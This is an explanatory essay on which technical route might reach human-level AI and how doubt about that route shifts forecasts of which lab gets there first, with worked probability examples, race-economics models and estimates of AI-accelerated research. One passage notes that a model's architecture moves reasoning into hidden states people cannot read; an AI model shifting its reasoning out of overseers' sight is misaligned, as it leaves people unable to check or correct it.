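# Which technical route will lead to human-level AI, and what doubt about it does to forecasts of who gets there first

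## What is being forecast, and what counts as a new route

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are openly trying to build it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and forecasters estimate which organisation will get there first. All three companies build large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further on feedback and practice tasks. Much of the improvement in these models has come from *scaling*, which means using more computing power, more data and bigger networks with broadly the same method. Some well-known researchers doubt that scaling will be enough to reach AGI. If they are right, today's leading companies might still get there first by adopting whatever method does work, or another organisation might beat them.

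A forecaster who names OpenAI as the favourite in autumn 2026 is betting on a method as well as a company, though the forecast probably states only the company. A likely reason for the choice is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September after its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That is a good reason to back OpenAI if AGI will be a bigger and better LLM. If AGI will instead learn mostly by acting in the world, the chips still help, but a lead in language models is worth much less.

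OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had settled the debate about how far text models can go, saying "it is going to go to AGI". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less sure. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that he puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. Anyone who agrees with Hassabis and picks OpenAI for its language models still has to explain why OpenAI would get there first if those ideas are missing.

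### Today's route and its rivals

A *route* (the field's usual word is "paradigm") is a technical approach to AGI, identified by what the system learns from and how it learns.

An LLM learns mainly from human text. The network reads a passage and guesses the next token, which is a word or part of one. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the next guess. Developers then refine the model. At first they mostly did this by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they liked. More recently they have added practice on tasks with checkable answers, such as code and mathematical proofs, where a program marks each attempt and the model adjusts and tries again. Finally, the developers freeze the parameters. Transformer credits the practice on checkable tasks with much of the recent progress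 in reasoning and coding, but most of what the models know still comes from the text.

*World models* learn to predict how an environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. Fei-Fei Li, founder of the startup World Labs, writes in an essay quoted by AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) that language models learn the statistics of text, while world models learn the statistics of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how an object responds to force. World models therefore train on video and other sensory input more than on text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also wants to change what the network predicts. A video generator has to produce every pixel, but his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) compresses a scene into an abstract summary and makes its predictions at that level, so it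 can ignore irrelevant detail. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen.

*Reinforcement learning from scratch* uses no human data. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and LLM developers already use it in the practice stage just described. David Silver, who led this research at DeepMind until 2026, wants the rewards to produce the intelligence rather than only refine it. His precedent is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without training on any human games.

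*Neurosymbolic* systems combine a learned network with explicit rules or concepts. In the 1970s researchers tried rules alone, asking doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and writing the answers as hundreds of if-then statements. People could read the resulting programs, but they broke easily. The modern version usually keeps the LLM. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, would add a symbolic procedure to it, modelled on a human mind that keeps revising its own graph of concepts, whereas an LLM's parameters stay fixed after training.

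*Brain-like learning algorithms* are harder to define, because the term refers more to a goal than to a specific design. Brains learn from little data and use little power. A teenager in Florida can take the driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Whoever found the brain's learning procedure might be able to build AI that learns as efficiently. AI systems already use one possible piece of it, an algorithm called temporal difference learning. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described it in the 1980s, and the brain's dopamine system was later found to use it too. Adam Marblestone, another former DeepMind scientist, suspects that people may be better only at learning what matters in a human world, not at learning in general. If so, copying the brain's procedure would help less with tasks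 like predicting how a protein folds.

These labels overlap. Temporal difference learning belongs to two of them, and Cao's system has an LLM inside it. An LLM may also learn a world model. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found a representation of the board inside the network. But in a later experiment, a network that gave near-flawless driving directions for New York had an internal map full of impossible streets.

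### How much has to change

The routes have no sharp boundaries between them, so whether AGI will need a new one depends partly on how big a change has to be to count as new. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander arranges the discoveries behind today's LLMs as an evolutionary tree and asks how recent a common ancestor AGI and LLMs will share. He uses the tree to argue that even a large change could come soon. The dates below are his, but the verdicts apply the definition of a route given above.

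| Discovery | Date | Would replacing it make a new route? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, then networks with several layers | 1950s, 1967 | Yes. The system would no longer learn by adjusting connections at all |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | Yes. The learning procedure itself would be different |
| The transformer and the LLM | 2017 | Yes if text prediction goes; no if only the network's wiring changes |
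| Human feedback, chatbots | 2022 | No. This refines a model that already exists |
| Reasoning at run time | 2024 | No, but the training behind it is a borderline case |

Alexander expects the oldest branches to survive. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The best-known sceptics mostly object to the 2017 entry. LeCun thinks the first AGIs may well come out of deep learning but won't be LLMs. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. These changes differ in size, so a forecaster who groups them as "LLMs won't get there" loses information about who might benefit.

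The 2017 entry covers both the transformer, which is an architecture, or plan for wiring the network, and the LLM, which results from training such a network on a vast amount of text. A network with a different architecture trained on the same text still learns from the same material in the same way, so a new architecture alone doesn't count as a new route here. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a "recurrent depth" architecture, which moves part of the model's reasoning out of written text and into hidden internal states, according to *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, from the Chinese business site 钛媒体. That is a large engineering change, and it worries safety researchers because people can't read the hidden part, but it is not a new route. This definition has a drawback, since a secret architecture could change the ranking of the large labs as much as a new source of learning could. But the lead would then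 change hands *within* a route, and forecasters who extrapolate from today's race already have some reason to allow for that.

Reasoning at run time is harder to classify. A model that reasons this way writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it gets much of its skill from practice on checkable tasks rather than from existing text. If developers increase the share of practice every year, most of what the system can do will eventually come from trial and error. The LLM will then have become something close to Silver's proposal with a head start from text, without anyone announcing a change. A workable rule is that the route has changed once *the greater part* of a system's ability comes from a different source or a different way of learning. No one can measure those shares precisely, so the rule will leave some cases open, but it settles many.

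Continual learning is a good test of what counts as a new route. A system with this ability keeps learning from what it encounters in use, which a model with frozen parameters can't do in the ordinary sense. There are at least two quite different ways to provide it.

The easy way is to give the model a memory and leave its parameters unchanged. Nvidia did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar games on a 64-by-64 grid without giving it the rules or the goal. Nvidia added a memory that persists when the model's working context fills up, and a supervisor that notices when the agent is repeating itself and pushes it to try another strategy. The score rose from 30.16% to 100%, according to the Chinese AI outlet 新智元 in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected within hours that the perfect score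 was only on the public demonstration games, not the full benchmark, and his point seems right. GPT-6 Astra's score also depends on the software around the model. 钛媒体 reports 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which retains the model's earlier reasoning, and 62.7% in a neutral set-up. Memory evidently helps a lot, but the lessons are stored in notes that an unchanged LLM reads, and nearly all its ability to use them came from the original training, so this is the same route by the rule above.

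The harder way is to let the parameters themselves change as the system works, in response to how its actions turn out. Such a system meets both halves of the definition, because it learns from its own experience and does so continuously. Whether it counts as a new route depends on how much it learns this way. An assistant that picks up one office's filing habits is still an LLM with a useful extra. A system that starts from a text-trained model and then learns most of its science, or most of its trade, on the job has changed route, even though it is closely related to today's chatbots. Altman has said that AGI will take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and no big one (Forbes, quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). Continual learning through parameter changes may be the sort of breakthrough he has in mind, and it falls on the boundary between extending LLMs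 and taking a new route.

### First at what, and who decides

Nvidia's experiment raises another difficulty. If a wrapper like the one Nvidia put around Anthropic's model ever produced AGI, it would be unclear which of the two companies had got there first.

What counts as human-level AI depends on the test. OpenAI's charter uses an economic one, requiring highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to 钛媒体, DeepMind looks for general problem-solving across domains, Anthropic cares about how a model handles situations that its training never covered, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes asking whether an AI can do any intellectual task that an employer could hire a person for. Microsoft reportedly required a system able to generate $100 billion in profits, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'*.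 A company could fail that test for lack of customers even if its AI had human-level abilities. The choice of test can also determine which lab is first. If one lab's agents could do most paid office work but failed at unfamiliar puzzles, and a rival's could solve the puzzles but had hardly any users, each lab would be first under a different definition.

The first lab to build human-level AI may not be the first to release or announce it. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold. A lab could reach human-level AI in private, and a less cautious rival could then get the credit by announcing first.

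Developers also judge their own progress towards AGI, and their incentives in doing so have changed. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Under the April 2026 revision, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 without exclusivity, and declaring AGI no longer triggers any change in terms. But 钛媒体 reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives each an obvious motive to sound close to AGI.

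Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Alex Heath of TIME that the company was not quite there but would by the end of the year have an internal system that he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company at 80% of the way (*Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, 26 August 2026). Altman's commitment is weak because the system is internal and he is the judge. 钛媒体 suggests that it would be strong if it required evidence that the system clearly beats people on a broad set of economically valuable tasks, with someone outside the company choosing the sample of tasks.

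Later statements from OpenAI's leaders have blurred the claim further. On 3 September, at the launch of Astra, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether the model qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Altman then dismissed AGI declarations as marketing. He had already called AGI "a very sloppy term" in a January 2025 interview, summarised in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. At the end of September he announced that OpenAI had met a more modest goal, an "AI research intern", as Constantin (2026) reports in *'We now have an AI research intern'*. On 2 December he promised that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows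 of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). As of 5 December OpenAI does not appear to have announced the internal system.

A forecasting question would have resolved in OpenAI's favour on 3 September if a company president's word were enough, but it would still be open if it required a formal declaration or outside verification.

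## How doubt about the route changes the odds for each developer

Suppose a forecaster has settled on a test for AGI and wants the chance that a particular developer passes it first. That chance differs from route to route, so the forecaster has to estimate it for each route and then combine the estimates:

P(developer i first) = sum over routes k of P(route k gets there first) × P(i first, given k)

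Here i is a developer, such as OpenAI, and k is a route, such as LLMs. P(route k gets there first) is the chance that the first system to pass the test comes by route k. This can be lower than the chance that route k could reach AGI at all, because LLMs, for example, might be able to reach it but lose to a quicker route. P(i first, given k) is the chance that developer i builds the winning system if that system comes by route k. Multiplying the two gives the chance that developer i gets there first by route k.

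This is ordinary probability theory, so people with different views on LLMs have no reason to dispute it. It requires a list of routes that don't overlap, and the chances of the routes add up to 1 only if we assume that somebody eventually reaches AGI.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example and its later variations are invented to show how the arithmetic works. The frontrunner is the most advanced organisation today. Newcomers are everyone outside the large labs, including startups, university groups and state programmes.

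| Route | Chance it gets there first | Frontrunner wins, given the route | Another large lab wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| New method needing much computing power | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| New method needing little computing power | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The frontrunner's chips would still be useful if a new method needed a lot of compute, but most of its lead in LLMs wouldn't carry over. If the new method needs little compute, the chips hardly matter, and newcomers benefit from being numerous.

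The frontrunner's overall chance of getting there first is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.37. The same calculation gives the other large labs 0.455 between them and newcomers 0.175. Nearly half of the newcomers' total comes from the cheap method, although this forecaster gives that method only a 10% chance.

Now take a second forecaster who has the same opinion of every developer but is less sure of LLMs, and who gives the three routes probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. This difference alone lowers the frontrunner's chance to 0.28 and the other large labs' chance to 0.395, and nearly doubles the newcomers' chance, to 0.325.

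Most of that rise comes from the low-compute method. Each percentage point that moves from LLMs to this method adds 0.75 of a point to the newcomers' total, whereas a point that moves to the compute-heavy method adds only 0.25. The frontrunner, at 0.28, could easily remain the single organisation most likely to get there first, because the newcomers' 0.325 is divided among a great many.

The large labs might also *absorb* a new route, meaning that they invent it themselves, copy it, hire the people behind it or buy their company in time to keep their lead. The 0.30 that newcomers get from the compute-heavy method already allows for some absorption. If the labs were instead certain to absorb that method completely, the race would end as it would have with LLMs. The odds for the compute-heavy method would then become 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and the totals would change as follows.

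| | Frontrunner | Other large labs | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in LLMs | 0.37 | 0.455 | 0.175 |
| Doubtful about LLMs | 0.28 | 0.395 | 0.325 |
| Confident, compute-heavy method absorbed | 0.41 | 0.465 | 0.125 |
| Doubtful, compute-heavy method absorbed | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Doubt still changes the odds here, but only because the doubtful forecaster also raised the chance of the low-compute method from 0.1 to 0.25. Doubt about whether LLMs are enough would not change them by itself. If the forecaster moves 0.3 from LLMs to the compute-heavy method and leaves the rest alone, newcomers' chance stays at 0.125 with full absorption, and the large labs' odds don't change either. Without full absorption, newcomers' chance rises from 0.175 to 0.25. So a forecaster can be very sceptical of LLMs and still favour today's leaders, provided the missing idea needs a lot of computing power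 and the large labs get hold of it in time. The record of past leaders is the best evidence on whether they would.

### Adding the date

To add dates to the example, suppose there are just two routes, LLMs and a new one. LLMs have a 70% chance of being able to reach AGI. If they can, they get there at a rate of 0.3 a year, an average wait of a little over three years. The new route reaches AGI at a rate of 0.05 a year, an average wait of 20 years, whether or not LLMs can. These numbers are also illustrative.

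If a route has a constant rate of success, the chance that it has not produced human-level AI after t years is e^(−rate × t). When two routes are pursued at the same time, their rates add, and each route's chance of succeeding first is its share of the combined rate. Economists use the same rule for patent races. In *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), a firm's chance of winning is its share of the field's total effort when successes arrive randomly at a constant rate.

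For arrivals within two years, the calculation runs like this:

- If LLMs can reach AGI (chance 0.7), the combined rate is 0.35 and the chance of an arrival within two years is 1 − e^(−0.7) = 0.503. LLMs get six-sevenths of these arrivals and the new route one-seventh. That makes 0.7 × 0.503 × 6/7 = 0.302 for LLMs and 0.050 for the new route.
- If LLMs can't (chance 0.3), only the new route is running. The chance of an arrival is 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095, which adds 0.3 × 0.095 = 0.029 to the new route.

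The new route therefore has 0.079 out of a total of 0.381, or about 21%.

The chance that no one has reached AGI after ten years is e^(−3.5) = 0.030 if LLMs can reach it and e^(−0.5) = 0.607 if they can't. The chance that LLMs get there first, but only after ten years, is 0.7 × 0.030 × 6/7 = 0.018. For the new route, the chance is 0.003 from the case where LLMs can reach AGI but lose, plus 0.3 × 0.607 = 0.182 from the case where they can't, or 0.185 in total. The new route therefore accounts for about 91% of the 0.203 chance that AGI arrives after ten years. Its share is this high because LLMs able to reach AGI at this speed would almost always have done so within ten years, so if no one has reached it by then, LLMs probably can't.

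Combining these shares with the odds from the first example gives the odds for each developer. The last two columns below show the newcomers' chance, first if the new route is the compute-heavy method and then if it is the one that needs little compute.

| When AGI arrives | Chance of that date | New route's share | Newcomers, compute-heavy method | Newcomers, cheap method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
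| Within 2 years | 38% | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| 2 to 10 years | 42% | 33% | 13% | 30% |
| After 10 years | 20% | 91% | 28% | 73% |
| Any date | 100% | 40% | 15% | 35% |

A 35% chance for newcomers is right on average here, but it is too high for the next ten years and far too low after that. A forecast of the winner should therefore come with a forecast of the date. Someone who expects AGI within two years should not use the all-dates figure. That figure is also unsuitable for a forecasting question that closes in 2030, which covers only early arrivals.

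The odds should also shift as time passes, even without news about any startup. After t years without AGI, the chance that LLMs can reach it falls to 0.7e^(−0.3t) / (0.7e^(−0.3t) + 0.3). That is 56% after two years, 34% after five and 10% after ten.

Taking a date from one source and a winner from another can also make a forecast inconsistent. Many published dates come from models that project when computing power will match some anchor, typically an estimate of the brain's capacity. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that the step from brain-equivalent computing power to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". A date from such a model already depends on a view about what AGI needs, so pairing it with a winner forecast that relies heavily on cheap new methods probably combines incompatible assumptions about how AGI will be built.

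### Two assumptions that matter

The timing example gives the new route the same speed whether or not LLMs can reach AGI, which is doubtful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that continued progress with current methods weakens the incentive to invest in alternatives, which carry more risk, take longer to produce returns and could leave developers with expensive infrastructure that no longer suits the work. If so, the new route should be slower in the world where LLMs are succeeding. Cutting its rate there from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers its share of arrivals within two years from 21% to 14%, but its share of arrivals after ten years only from 91% to 87%. The new route could instead be faster in that world if better LLMs do much of the research that finds it. Either way, its share after ten years changes little, because almost all of its arrivals that late happen in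 the world where LLMs fail.

The result depends much more on the other assumption, that LLMs will reach AGI quickly if they can reach it at all. But a long wait might mean that the problem is hard for every route. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies this ambiguity and uses AGI as one of his examples, since a researcher may know neither which architecture will work nor how large the system has to be. In his model, each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem as a whole is either easy or hard. The researcher can't observe either fact directly, so when an approach hasn't yet succeeded, it could be flawed or just need more time than expected.

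Failure on one approach can raise the chance that another is valid, because it suggests that the other approach's earlier failures were due to the problem's difficulty. In one of Wu's numerical cases, half of all approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast on an easy problem. Under his formula, the first approach has a 20.1% chance of being valid after one unit of unsuccessful effort. After another unsuccessful unit, spent on a second approach, the first approach's chance rises to 20.8%. The expected speed of success still falls.

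To apply this kind of assumption to the timing example, suppose there is an even chance that the problem is hard, and that a hard problem cuts both routes to a fifth of their speed. The new route then accounts for 20% of arrivals within two years, almost the same as before. Its share of arrivals after ten years falls from 91% to 62%, because LLMs may just be slow and could still get there first. A later arrival still makes the new route more likely, but 91% is far too high an estimate for anyone who doesn't know how fast LLMs ought to succeed.

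Wu also finds that if the difficulty is known, a researcher's best plan is to give each new approach a fixed amount of effort, then drop it for good. If the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to dropped approaches. A large lab that turned away from LLMs after years of little progress might therefore be right to come back to them.

### How rivals choose their routes

In the formula, the odds within each route are fixed properties of the developers. In a real race, developers choose their routes partly based on what the others are doing, and those choices change the odds.

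Recent models of the AI race mostly study decisions other than the choice of method. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs decide how much research to do when going faster improves their chance of the prize but adds to a common danger. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms decide how far to push the technology before stopping. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China choosing between cooperation and sabotage. The more general economics of research races is more useful for studying the choice of method.

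The model closest to the timing example is in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020). Two firms race for one breakthrough. Each can use a slow method that is sure to work eventually or a faster one that may never work, and each can see what the other is doing. LLMs correspond to the fast, uncertain method, even though they are the established technology. If the firms are equally capable, both should use the fast method until their belief that it can work drops to the slow method's rate divided by the fast method's rate, and then switch. With the illustrative numbers, that threshold is 0.05/0.3, or one-sixth. Belief in LLMs falls from 70% to one-sixth after about 8.2 years without AGI.

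Two equal labs could therefore sensibly spend most of a decade ignoring a route that has a 40% chance of eventually winning. Newcomers would have the new route to themselves for that time, but then the large labs would all move to it at once, so a late win for the new route would not guarantee a win for newcomers. The model probably understates newcomers' advantage, though. Because its rates are constant, eight years of experience with a method give a firm no head start over one that has just adopted it, which is implausible for any research programme.

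When one firm is better at the fast method and the winner takes nearly everything, the weaker firm keeps using that method for longer than its own chances justify. Das and Klein's explanation is that each failure by the weaker firm makes both firms more pessimistic about the method, so the stronger firm gives up its best method sooner. By this reasoning, a large lab that trails at LLMs might keep working on them.

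Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about trailing firms. His two rivals advance one step at a time and choose between two research paths at every step. If both take the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them doesn't change. A firm that is far behind can't catch up that way, so it leans towards the other path even when that path is slightly less promising. The leader leans towards the better path, and on average its lead grows. If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it. The conclusions differ because Das and Klein's firms seek a single breakthrough, while a trailing firm in Cabral's model needs to succeed when the leader fails. Which model better fits the AI race depends on whether AGI requires one discovery or a long run of improvements.

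*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) adds cost to the argument. In its model, the conventional method becomes more expensive the further a firm falls behind, because the firm has more knowledge and equipment to acquire. An eccentric method succeeds less often but costs the same for every firm. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the eccentric method, and a single success puts it ahead. The paper's real-world example is superconductivity. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, neither an expert in organics, instead tried a family of metal oxides called perovskites and beat the temperature record by a wide margin.

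For the AI example, this means newcomers will choose unfashionable routes partly because they can't afford the fashionable one. The number of startups working on world models or brain-like learning is therefore weak evidence that those routes will get to AGI first. It is better evidence about the other term in the formula, the chance that a newcomer wins *if* one of those routes gets there first.

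The large labs may also be pursuing routes that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) showed in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that when the winner takes everything, rivals tend to choose projects that are more alike than society would want. A firm that tries something different makes it more likely that somebody succeeds when the others fail. Society gains whoever succeeds, but the firm gains only if it wins, so it has too little reason to be different. If the large labs crowd together like this, other routes would get too little effort. Those routes would then be less likely to win, and the large labs would be less well placed if one of them did.

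It is unclear how far this applies to AI. *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) models two firms choosing between two projects, one of which is right. The firms don't crowd too much onto one project if the projects differ only in how likely they are to be right, but if they also differ in cost, there can be too much duplication or too little. The routes to AGI probably differ enormously in cost, so theory alone doesn't settle whether too many labs are pursuing the same route.

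Absorption can fail for strategic reasons too. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can each build a product with an old technology or look for a faster one. Suppose, again for illustration, that the old technology takes ten years on average and the new one takes two years once a firm has found it. If finding it takes three years on average, the paper's formula implies that both firms search, and that each keeps searching even after its rival succeeds. If finding it takes seven, neither searches. If it takes five, both search at first, but once one finds the new technology, the other stops looking and uses the old one, hoping to finish first. In that case, a large lab that learned of a startup's breakthrough might respond by training a bigger LLM.

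That result assumes that firms can see each other's discoveries and cannot buy licences to use them. Kim and Poggi also allow for patents, licences and secrecy. They find that firms hide a discovery when the prize is large enough and the law strongly protects a rival that had privately made the same discovery. The prize for AGI is presumably very large, so a lab hoping to copy a new route may learn of it late.

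### Blends, several routes at once, and the unknown

Some systems will combine routes, so it is hard to keep the routes in the formula from overlapping. Suppose the first AGI is an LLM with a new kind of continual learning built in. A forecaster who classes it as an LLM gives newcomers a 0.05 chance, and one who classes it as the compute-heavy new method gives them 0.30, even though both may expect the same machine. It is better to list the blend as a separate route. Newcomers' odds on it probably lie between those two figures, since the large labs would own the best language models to build on. If 0.15 of the doubtful forecaster's 0.35 for the compute-heavy method belongs to such a blend, and newcomers have a 0.10 chance on it, their overall chance falls from 0.325 to 0.295.

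When a developer pursues several routes at once, its effort can change both terms of the formula, so a forecaster has to update both. In the timing example, if only newcomers work on the new route, at a rate of 0.05 a year, they have a 40% chance of winning by it. If a large lab then starts an equally strong programme on that route without slowing its work on LLMs, the route's combined rate doubles and its chance of getting there first rises from 40% to 47.5%. But the lab takes half of those wins, so the newcomers' chance falls to about 24% even though their route has become more likely to win.

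A forecaster can reserve some probability for a route that nobody has thought of, but has little basis for saying who would win by it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that the energy, computing power and data that a new paradigm would need are hard to predict, which makes forecasts beyond such a shift "quite vacuous". An honest forecast would therefore give a range. If the confident forecaster from the first example reserves 0.1 and scales down the known routes to make room, the newcomers' total lies between 0.16, if they never win by the unknown route, and 0.26, if they always do. If the forecaster reserves 0.3, the range runs from 0.12 to 0.42, which also includes the doubtful forecaster's original figure.

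## The view that today's route suffices and today's leaders will finish first

In the worked example, the large labs win 95% of the time if LLMs are the first route to reach AGI. People who expect today's leaders to finish first believe roughly this, mostly on the basis of money, and also make the technical claim that LLMs will reach AGI.

Scaling is expensive. A lab needs chips for training runs as large as GPT-6 Astra's, and more chips to test new ideas and to serve customers, whose payments then fund further chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

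Data is becoming expensive too. Anyone can collect text from the web, but practice tasks in skilled work need experts to write and check them. The research firm SemiAnalysis recently built GDPx, a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 specialised data companies helped produce 206 tasks, and training a model takes far more tasks than testing one. A lab also needs engineers who have run training at this scale before, and most of them already work for the large labs. A startup trying to beat OpenAI with OpenAI's method would need all of this before it had any customers, so a chance as low as 5% for newcomers on this route is plausible.

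### How automated AI research could widen a lead

LLMs now help build new LLMs, which could make the leaders even harder to catch. A lab trains a model that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Researchers who use it find better algorithms sooner. Anthropic has called these improvements "compute multipliers", because each one lets a lab get more out of the same chips. The lab builds them into its next model, which is better at research, and the cycle repeats.

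METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 measuring how much AI R&D there had sped up. Its main finding, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

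The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same benchmark scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic's own figures broadly agree with METR's estimate, however. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

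Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve through better software and more training compute, and AI research mainly speeds up the software. If software used to supply half of all progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total while compute grew at its old rate. If it supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast.

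Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, their time and their experiments matter about equally:

Software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, doubling software progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas running out first and very roughly estimates that doubling progress takes ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. If Cotra is right, each researcher gets through roughly ten days' work in a day, but the company's models improve only twice as fast.

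Whether this widens a lead depends on who can use the models. Suppose lab B is six months behind lab A and each lab gets help only from its own models. B then goes through the same acceleration six months after A and, if nothing else changes, reaches AGI six months after A. The lead stays at six months, but the gap in ability grows because each month now brings more progress, so B needs more and more luck to jump ahead. If B can instead use A's best model for its own research, the two labs speed up together. At double the old pace, B would need only three months to close a gap that would have taken it six.

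A's lead can also grow in months only if A turns its better models into something B lacks, such as more revenue and therefore more chips. The argument for a runaway leader is strongest if the leader keeps its best models private and still makes a lot of money. Labs do keep strong models private, at least for a while. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones, and run them with vastly more computing power than ordinary users can.

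### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a mathematical model of this feedback. It has three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
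- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI, though it is a higher bar than matching ordinary humans.

The model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both speed up the search for better software, which makes effective compute grow faster. The forecasters estimate the starting values, partly from data and partly by judgement, and the model turns them into a spread of possible dates.

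These dates have moved a long way in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of SAR before 2029. On 10 November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

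Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They had previously forecast that this was very unlikely. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%. They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
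| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit from each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
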